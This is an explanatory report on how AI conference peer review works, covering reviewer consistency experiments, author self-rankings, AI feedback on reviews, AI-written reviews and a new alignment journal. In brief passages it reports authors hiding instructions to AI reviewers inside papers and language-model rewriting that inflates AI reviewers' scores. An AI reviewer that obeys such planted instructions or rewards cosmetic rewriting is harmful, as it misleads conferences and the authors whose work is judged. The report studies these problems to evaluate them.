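Beygelzimer and colleagues moved the acceptance threshold in the 2021 data to examine whether a conference could make better decisions by accepting only the very best papers. Most accepted papers get a poster, and the committees recommend a few for a talk, either a full "oral" or a shorter "spotlight".

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Disagreement expected by chance | Accepted papers the other committee would reject |
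|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 89% |
| Without borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 51% |
| With borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 43% |

The first row shows why the raw disagreement rate can mislead. One committee recommended 29 papers for talks and the other 25, but they agreed on only three. They therefore disagreed on 26 + 22 = 48 papers, which is only 5.4% of the 882 because both committees passed over nearly all of them. But 48 of the 54 recommendations, or 89%, did not have the other committee's support, which is only slightly better than random choice would have done.

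A model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to about 6,000 scores from 2014 helps to explain this. It splits each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once the conference corrects for lenient and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variation is personal opinion that other reviewers don't share.

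A paper with one of the highest scores is usually good, but it has usually also had reviewers who happened to like it. When a second committee reviews the same paper, the reviewers' opinions differ, so its score tends to fall. The higher the threshold, the fewer papers can clear it on quality alone. Taste also affects which papers become talks, because area chairs choose them partly for their interest to a broad audience. More reviewers per paper would make scores more consistent because their opinions partly cancel out, but in Cortes and Lawrence's simulations each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

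These are calculations about thresholds, and no conference randomly assigned papers to stricter or more generous committees. Reviewers who knew that only 3% of papers would be accepted might have read them differently. Adding the borderline rejections to the accepted papers left the committees' advantage over chance at about 35%, the same as for the actual decisions, so a somewhat more generous conference would have been no more arbitrary by this measure.

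### Did the scores predict citations?

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that committees that accepted papers by their number of references would be perfectly consistent but useless. They also argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better than uniform ones, because a particular type of paper then won't be rejected every time.

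AI reviewers already show something like this problem. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relationship). When a language model rewrote the papers without improving the science, the agents' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. A conference that replaced its reviewers with such agents could therefore report better consistency while becoming easier to manipulate.

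Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores that human reviewers gave in 2014 with a measure from outside the review process, the papers' citations seven years later. They used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few extremely popular papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

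Even the second correlation, 0.22, is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so scores account for roughly 5% of the variation in citations among those rejected papers. One rejected paper gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, because it makes reviewers surer of their judgement and may also attract readers.

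The lack of a correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers is weaker evidence against peer review than it seems. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to detect. Citations also measure attention, and a mistaken or dangerous paper can attract plenty of it. But attention is part of what reviewers are trying to predict when they rate a paper's significance, and the accepted papers' scores were almost no help in predicting it.

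### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors may know things about their work that reviewers miss, but they have an interest in praising it. Asking them to rank their own papers by quality limits this problem, because they cannot put every paper first. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried this in 2023 with authors who had several submissions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers.

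They combined the rankings with review scores using isotonic regression, which changes the scores as little as possible while making them fit the author's order. If y is a paper's original score and r its adjusted score, the method minimises the sum of (y − r)² over all the author's papers, with the constraint that no paper's adjusted score is lower than that of a paper the author ranked below it.

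Suppose an author's four papers, A, B, C and D, receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks them A, C, B, D. The reviewers put B above C, contrary to the author's ranking. The smallest change that removes the conflict is to give both papers their average, (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. The adjusted scores are then 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, so the ranking can bring C level with B but not above it.

Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Su and colleagues tested whether the adjusted scores were better at predicting other reviewers' opinions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared both versions with the average of the paper's remaining scores. Adjustment lowered the mean squared error from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, a reduction of 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. Noise in the remaining scores adds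 the same amount to both errors, so the percentage improvement is probably greater for estimating what a very large group of reviewers would think. But conferences normally average three or four scores per paper, and rankings would probably improve that average less because it is already less noisy than a single score.

ICML promised authors that the rankings would not affect acceptance, so this was not a randomised trial of decisions. Only 30.4% of authors completed the survey. About 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. If it did count, a professor might favour a student who needs a job, or rank a borderline paper above one that is sure to be accepted.

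ICML began using the rankings in 2026. According to Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, area chairs learn when adjusted and original scores differ greatly, but not which is higher. They can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The policy also drew on a follow-up to the 2023 study, in which the papers authors ranked highest received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Authors' rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. In May 2026 Su and colleagues wrote that they were running a randomised experiment at ICML, with results due later in the year. The results should give a first idea of how authors behave when their rankings have consequences.

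### AI feedback for reviewers

In October and November 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference, ICLR ran a randomised trial that used AI to criticise the reviews rather than the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), from five copies of a language model. Two drafted comments on a review, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and quibbles, and the last put them in a standard format. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper had already answered, and rude remarks. For instance, a reviewer who called an assumption "strong" might get a suggestion to explain where it would fail. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

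Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692, and its feedback on the other 829 failed its own quality checks.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but they may have been the more diligent reviewers. The fair comparison includes everyone selected for feedback, whether or not they received or used it, and the gain for that group was 14 words per review. In the discussion, authors' replies grew by 6% and reviewers' answers to them by 5.5%.

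The evidence on quality is narrower. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews, all from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the revised reviews were more accurate. The system was not designed to add new criticisms, and it seldom pointed out misunderstandings because it had to support each such comment with a quotation from the paper. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The feedback made reviews more specific, but there is no good evidence that it changed which papers were accepted.

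### Two rules on reviewers' use of AI

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which compared two policies on reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026. The conference received 24,661 submissions. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the looser policy, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the ban.

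The policies made almost no difference to decisions. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers the organisers had moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the looser policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

A second test randomly assigned individual reviewers to the two policies and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Like the first, it found longer reviews under the looser policy and practically identical scores, but it found no difference in area chairs' ratings of the reviews. Length may partly explain the higher ratings in the first test, since adjusting for it halved the gap. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding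 useful information.

Many reviewers broke the rules they were under, so the trial measured the effect of a policy rather than of AI use itself. Neither policy allowed AI to evaluate a paper, so the near-zero effect on decisions doesn't show what would happen if a conference let AI recommend acceptance or rejection.

### Errors and ethical concerns

These experiments can measure how consistent decisions are and what happens when organisers change a procedure. Experimenters can also test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some, so that they know where the errors are. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. That is a poor result, but a single test cannot establish how often reviewers miss mistakes in general.

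Researchers have since run larger tests of this kind on AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark with 180 planted errors in machine-learning papers and 177 in astrophysics papers. The errors range from subtle to blatant and include faulty citations, numbers and mathematics. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. A conference could run the same test on its human reviewers, provided it removed the errors before publication.

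The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers some evidence on whether reviewers notice possible harm. Two sets of committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22/882), so the reviewers did share some idea of what to flag. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Ethics reviewers see only the flagged papers, so even excellent ones would miss most of the papers that a different committee would have flagged.

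Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. The review form listed areas of concern such as discrimination, privacy, legal compliance and inappropriate applications, but had no separate entry for dangerous model capabilities. Nobody established which of the 42 flagged papers deserved a flag, or how many harmful papers both committees missed.

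None of these experiments tested whether review steers a field towards safer work. To test this, a conference could send a random half of its potentially risky papers to ethics reviewers, then follow the authors for several years to see whether they changed their methods, withheld details or chose different projects. Rejection alone may not change much, because many rejected papers still appear elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found at least 427 in other conferences and journals, and another 253 online without a formal publisher.

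## Records of how conference and journal review works in practice

The NeurIPS experiments covered a few hundred papers each. Some conferences publish their scores, reviews and decisions, so researchers can study tens of thousands of ordinary submissions. They can use these records to estimate well how often something happens, but can seldom determine why.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

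NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, according to *Position* (Zhong, 2026), a paper that argues for rewarding reviewers. Submissions to ICML doubled in a year, from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 for the next conference, which accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026). Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also doubled, to nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, almost always without pay.

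The field has more researchers than it used to, and each publishes more. In *Position*, a critique of large conferences, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) divided the number of AI papers by the number of professors in the field, counting a professor who works in several areas as a fraction in each. The ratio more than doubled in ten years, to over 4.5 papers per professor per year.

Zhong blames the volume of submissions on incentives, because authors lose almost nothing by submitting an unfinished paper or resubmitting a rejected one. A cap on submissions per person would probably not help much. The most prolific author at ICLR 2025 was named on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven, so teams could meet a cap by dropping names and still submit every paper. ICML targeted the papers themselves in 2026, with stricter rules on submitting many papers with small variations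 on one theme, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues call "thinly sliced contributions" in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

The people who make the decisions are also overloaded. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2026) describes struggling to fit 16 papers around a job. At NeurIPS 2024, 195 senior area chairs shared 15,671 submissions, about 80 each. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. Discussion suffers too. In *Position*, a proposal for AI assistance in reviewing, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) found that most ICLR reviewers from 2019 to 2025 never answered authors' replies.

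### One score, different chances

A senior area chair with 80 papers has to rely heavily on scores. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tested whether the same score gives a paper the same chance of acceptance in every research area. They used software to sort 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics, then compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with nearly the same average score. ICLR accepted 29.6% of all papers scoring about 5.0, but the acceptance rate at that score averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

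These extremes exaggerate the problem, because picking the top and bottom five of 55 topics partly selects for luck, and because the typical score of an accepted paper changed over the six years. Within 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points, and chance could explain much of that. If a topic has 50 papers at that score and the conference accepts half of them, luck will typically move its rate by about 7 points either way.

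Xu and colleagues provide better evidence by testing all the larger topics together, allowing for score and year. In the strictest version of the test, differences this large would arise by chance a little under 3% of the time if topic didn't matter. Topic probably does matter, but usually much less than the extremes suggest.

Papers on fashionable subjects seem to need lower scores to get into ICLR. Papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, had an even chance of acceptance at a score of 4.94. Papers on activation functions, an older subject, needed 5.75 for the same chance. Reviewers of fashionable papers may simply be stricter, so a 5 from them indicates a better paper. Or area chairs may favour popular subjects, in which case review is steering researchers towards subjects that are already crowded. ICLR's records aren't enough to tell these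 explanations apart, and NeurIPS and ICML don't publish enough data to repeat the test.

### Reviews and papers written by AI

Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Software from the detection company Pangram had classed 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated. At least 8,015 papers (41%) received one or more of these reviews. Such software makes mistakes, and its results don't show whether a reviewer read the paper and gave an AI model their own opinions to write up. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with AI, so these reviews did not necessarily break its rules.

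Pangram found much less AI writing in the papers. It classed 199 submissions, about 1%, as entirely AI-generated, and about 9% of submissions seemed to have more than half of their text written by AI.

The AI reviews matched the conference's decisions less closely than the human reviews did. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human reviewers were better judges, because area chairs saw the reviews before deciding and may have ignored any that looked machine-made. AI reviews are also repetitive. When Baumann and colleagues generated their own, one model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. No phrase was nearly as common in the human reviews.

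Conferences disagree about how far reviewers may use AI. NeurIPS barred them from using it for the main reviewing tasks in 2025, ICLR permitted it for 2026, and ICML ran the two policies described earlier. ICML also watermarked the submission PDFs so that it could recognise some reviews that came from a language model. It found that about 1% of all reviews broke a ban the reviewers had agreed to, and it rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, as a penalty. The true share of violations must be higher, since a reviewer could avoid detection by not giving the model the PDF. Zhong expects the method to catch fewer people as more reviewers learn about it.

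Medical journals tend to worry more about confidentiality. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain why two biomedical journals still forbid reviewers to use AI at all. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript shares unpublished work with the company that runs the model, and that company may train on it. The journals cannot check whether a reviewer used a private system instead. The argument is weaker in AI research, where many manuscripts are already online as preprints.

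Rules for authors are looser. ICML lets them write with AI but rejects papers that contain hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, which some scientists have used to get favourable reviews. NeurIPS (2026) was stricter in its track for position papers, which argue for a view and seldom report experiments. It required humans to write substantially all of the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes.

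### The AAAI-26 pilot

For its 2026 conference, AAAI commissioned one clearly labelled AI review of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review, in addition to the human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment of AI reviews so far.

In a survey afterwards, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, according to Baumann and colleagues. They thought the AI was better at finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered, but also more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors of its own. They saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Every fully reviewed paper got an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the extra review changed any decisions.

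King and Worthington make a stronger claim for AI than the pilot's participants did. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before submission. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that they took 134 of rapidPeer's human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews in pairs and chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

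The editors' verdict is stronger evidence than the model's, since a language model may be biased toward another model's writing style, but ten pairs is a small sample. The judges also rated the reviews by rapidPeer's criteria, not by how many real errors each one found. The political scientist Paul Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the study provocative but thinks it overclaims. Two earlier comparisons at medical journals had conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

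Even if individual AI reviews are better, a conference that relied on a few models would still have the problem of reviews sharing the same mistakes. King asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". In AGI research, those companies would also supply the models that review work on their own products, including work that criticises them.

### Errors that reviewers let through

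*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tries to count the mistakes in published AI papers with a checker built on GPT-5. The checker looks for errors with a definite right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected errors and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor, and longer papers would have more errors even if their authors were no more careless than before.

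Invented references are easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1% of accepted papers. A false reference means that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't make the paper's result wrong.

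More serious errors are harder to count, though there are well-known examples. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to correct the record, begins with a paper on training models while protecting people's privacy, which won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2022. Other researchers replied that its method protected privacy no better than a simple alternative, and that one of its proofs assumed more than it set out to prove. In another case, a 2020 OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback presented a formula as exact when it was only an upper limit. Later studies of what happens when a model is trained too hard on such feedback used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether correcting it changes their results.

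The large conferences have no good way to correct a published paper. They have no permanent editorial board that could retract it, and they cannot make its authors withdraw it. Critics can write a blog post, but few readers of the original will see it. A published critique of one famous paper on fooling image classifiers has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would assess criticisms of earlier papers and the criticised authors could take part in the review. This would give critics more reason to do work that now brings them little reward, and more time to do it than the few weeks a reviewer gets. It would also protect authors from accusations that have not been examined by an independent expert.

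Several of the proposal's cases are disputes in which its own authors wrote the refutation, so it is partly a plea for more recognition of their work. They acknowledge that they also rely on anecdotes, because hardly anyone has studied criticism after publication. The proposed track would need expert reviewers, who are already scarce, and ambitious researchers might use it to attack rivals. Still, a conference could limit it to critiques of heavily cited or prize-winning papers, where an uncorrected mistake does the most damage.

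### Statements about harm

None of these checks tests whether a correct paper might be dangerous. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible harms and benefits. The incentive to write a good statement was weak because reviewers could not reject a paper solely for a poor one.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to limit the harm, but they varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) covers the statements from all the accepted papers. It concludes that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance, and that the process should have been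 more open to discussion. Because both studies examine what authors wrote, they cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a project.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and added a question about negative effects to a checklist. A checklist is quicker to complete, but authors can tick it without much thought. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant to help authors with their checklists, and Baumann and colleagues note that the assistant was useful but easy to game. Reviewers can still send a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, though the two committees in the 2021 experiment rarely flagged the same papers.

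By the time a paper reaches a conference, the authors have finished the research. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects before they are funded. Applicants to participating grant programmes must describe the risks of their project to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of professors from different disciplines responds, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

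Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated its first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme, in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered the survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are applicants' own opinions of a process that controlled their funding, and the evaluation had no comparison group. But an effect on design is more than anyone has shown for the NeurIPS statements. Unlike the conference, the panel could withhold money, though a company that pays for its own research would not need to apply.

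### Credits and AI assistance for reviewers

Conferences have tried to improve reviews through requirements and penalties. Some require every qualified author to review, which Zhong thinks produces rushed reviews from people with no interest in the paper. Others punish the worst reviewers. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviewing duties or written very poor reviews. Such a harsh penalty suits only extreme cases, and most bad reviews are just vague or careless.

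Zhong proposes a currency that researchers could earn at one conference and spend at another. An ordinary review might earn one point and an emergency review two, and outstanding reviewers might earn three more. Five points would let a reviewer skip an assignment, 50 would let an author add an expert reviewer for a disputed paper, and 100 would cover conference registration. Organisers could also deduct points for minor failings.

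At these rates, an author would have to write 50 ordinary reviews to get one extra review. Established researchers could manage that, but a student with a first paper could not, and the student may need the extra review more. Somebody also has to decide which reviews are outstanding. Since people tend to overrate long reviews, the currency could reward padding. A conference could run a simple test of the idea by offering only the smaller rewards and keeping extra reviews free.

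Wei and colleagues would rather give reviewers better tools. They propose AI that checks a reviewer's claims against the literature, points out vague criticism, and summarises unresolved disagreements for the area chair. People would still make the decisions. They admit that current systems are poor at finding deep faults in reasoning. They also want conferences to record why reviewers change their scores and which reply settled which objection. Without that information, they argue, a model will learn to imitate how a review looks more easily than the thinking behind it.

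Baumann and colleagues oppose letting AI write reviews until somebody has tested it properly, though they do not object to every use of AI. They also worry that authors will have a language model rewrite a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. In their test, such rewriting raised the papers' scores and made the papers about 6.5% more similar to one another. The ICLR trial of AI feedback gives some support to the more modest assistance that Wei and colleagues propose.

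### A new journal for alignment research

Some researchers have given up on reforming the conferences and started their own journal, the Alignment Journal. It covers AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and focuses on theory that might still apply to AI far more capable than today's. Its founders think that conferences overvalue short-term gains in performance, and that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the subject.

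The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. Under one schedule it has suggested, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, and that fee is doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the review is finished before the four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper and compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

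The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", appears beside the authors' abstract. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and suggests who should read the paper. Authors need not agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot get the reviewers or editors to change something they object to. The journal publishes reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper. Reviewers and authors may use AI freely, provided they take responsibility for the result.

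The founders tried payments and reviewer abstracts at a small conference, ODYSSEY, in 2025. Reviewers could earn up to $500, and each paper cost about $850. First reports arrived promptly, but follow-up replies were slow. The abstracts caused little conflict. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions. They admit that payment could cause quarrels over what counts as excellent, tempt editors to favour friends, or look like a way for researchers to take donors' money for themselves. Some government employees and foreign students may not accept payment.

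To be accepted, a paper must be correct, improve the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should also remain significant without reference to any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors therefore turn away new benchmarks, tests of model capabilities, and findings about a model's internals unless they come with a theoretical advance. They are also unlikely to review work on human–AI interaction, cognitive science, security practice, or the ethics and governance of AI. These criteria leave out much of the evidence companies use to decide whether to release a model, and several disciplines that might challenge that evidence.

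Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. Advisory board members can hear complaints against the editors but normally take no part in decisions on papers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, with more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research. None of these funders is a frontier AI company, but one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one adviser works at OpenAI.

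The journal requires authors to post a preprint under their own names before they submit. It therefore cannot keep a dangerous result from becoming public, and its reviewers know whose work they are judging. In this respect, its process resembles the system Heesen and Bright recommended.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open to all authors from 22 October 2026. On that day, its homepage listed no published papers and four under review, two of which had no reviewers yet.

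## Measurements of collaboration between disciplines

The Alignment Journal's criteria exclude several disciplines that study AI, but one journal is weak evidence about the whole field. Publication records cover far more researchers and show who wrote with whom, which papers they cited and which subjects they wrote about.

### Co-authorship, citations and text

Researchers measure co-authorship between disciplines by assigning each author to a discipline, usually based on earlier publications, and counting the papers whose authors come from more than one. A joint paper is good evidence that people worked together, but it doesn't show how much each of them contributed. A philosopher who redesigned an experiment counts the same as one who only commented on a draft.

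Citation studies count how often papers in one field refer to papers in another. They can detect influence between people who have never met, but a passing mention usually counts as much as a borrowed method. Text analysis looks for subjects or vocabulary in the papers themselves. It can identify a computer scientist who writes about unemployment, but not whether that person has read any economics.

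These measures can give different results for the same field. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, compared 26,374 neuroscience papers that mention AI terms with 829,317 that do not, all from 1970 to 2019. Almost every neuroscience journal published some AI work, though a small set published much more than the rest. Yet the researchers who did this work became increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists in the co-authorship network, so AI methods had spread further through the discipline than collaboration with AI specialists had.

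### Who writes about AI's effects on society

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, combined co-authorship data with text analysis in a study of 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 on arXiv, where most AI researchers post preprints. An author counted as a computer scientist if at least 90% of their publications were in computer science or engineering. The same rule defined two other groups, one for the natural sciences and medicine and one for the social sciences and humanities. Authors with more varied records got two labels.

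The team then trained software on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise mentions of ethical values, such as fairness or safety, and of social issues, such as misinformation or public health. They ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. The last row of this table combines two of their categories.

| Authors | Societal sentences in an average paper | Share of all societal text, 2014 | Share of all societal text, 2024 |
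|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Some social scientists or humanists, no natural scientists | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Some natural scientists or medical researchers | 12.5–13.2% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Teams with social scientists or humanists were also more likely to make a societal issue their main research question (35% of papers, compared with 8% for computer scientists alone). But over the decade, these teams' share of societal text fell, and the share written by computer scientists alone rose by almost exactly the same amount.

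The paper states in one sentence that about 75% of teams are interdisciplinary, but its graph caption describes teams of computer scientists as the majority in every year. The other numbers support the caption. If only a quarter of papers came from computer scientists alone, at 7.8% societal text each, those papers could supply at most about 17% of all societal text. If three quarters did, they would supply between 53% and 65%, which fits the reported rise from 49.0% to 71.2%.

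The fall to 3.8% exaggerates the retreat of social scientists in two ways. A team with a sociologist and a doctor is counted in the last row, whose share hardly changed. And because 3.8% is a share of a growing total, teams in this category wrote more societal text in 2024 than in 2014 if the total grew more than about sevenfold. arXiv also leaves out much of what social scientists write about AI, because they publish it in their own journals.

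Adding a sociologist to a team may not change what the team writes. The same pattern would appear if groups that already wanted to study hate speech recruited sociologists. When Markus and colleagues controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length, the gap between teams with social scientists and teams of computer scientists shrank from 13.1 percentage points to 5.6. When they lowered the threshold for a single label from 90% to 80%, it shrank to 2.7. The direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on who counts as a social scientist.

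The text measure is also broad. Under the labelling instructions, a sentence could count as societal just for mentioning political tweets as data, and medical imaging was one of the most common societal topics. The figures therefore measure how often authors mention society, not how well they understand it or whether they changed a system as a result. Markus and colleagues suggest that computer scientists may be responding to impact statements and ethics workshops, or moving from basic methods to applications. Some may be computational social scientists whom the 90% rule counts as computer scientists.

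### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Even among researchers who worry about AI, many work in separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two traditions. AI safety grew out of concern that people might lose control of very capable systems. It became a technical programme with the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and the social study of technology. It focuses on harm already happening, such as discrimination by biased hiring software, and on who should answer for it.

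Some ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, and some engineers complain that demands for "justice" give them nothing definite to build. But the groups also study similar problems under different names. For example, safety researchers working on interpretability try to find out how a model reaches its answers, while ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent to the people affected.

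To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both. Their main analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

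The reported homophily, the share of co-author links that join people from the same group, is 83.1%. For example, four safety researchers and four ethics researchers might share ten links: four between safety researchers, four between ethics researchers, and two between the groups. Homophily would then be 8/10, or 80%. If the ten links were placed at random, about 43% would be expected to stay within a group, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs come from the same group.

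Homophily should be compared with chance because group sizes alone can make it high. With nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are from the same group, so random links would average 80% homophily. The groups Roytburg and Miller studied are closer in size, and the 83.1% homophily they found was well above what they got by shuffling the labels or rewiring the links.

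### How the keywords affect the result

Changing how researchers are labeled can change homophily even if the same people work together. Suppose one safety researcher in the eight-person example has both of the crossing links and one link to a safety colleague. If slightly different keywords led to this person being labeled an ethics researcher, the two crossing links would become internal and the link to the colleague would become the only crossing link, raising homophily from 80% to 90%.

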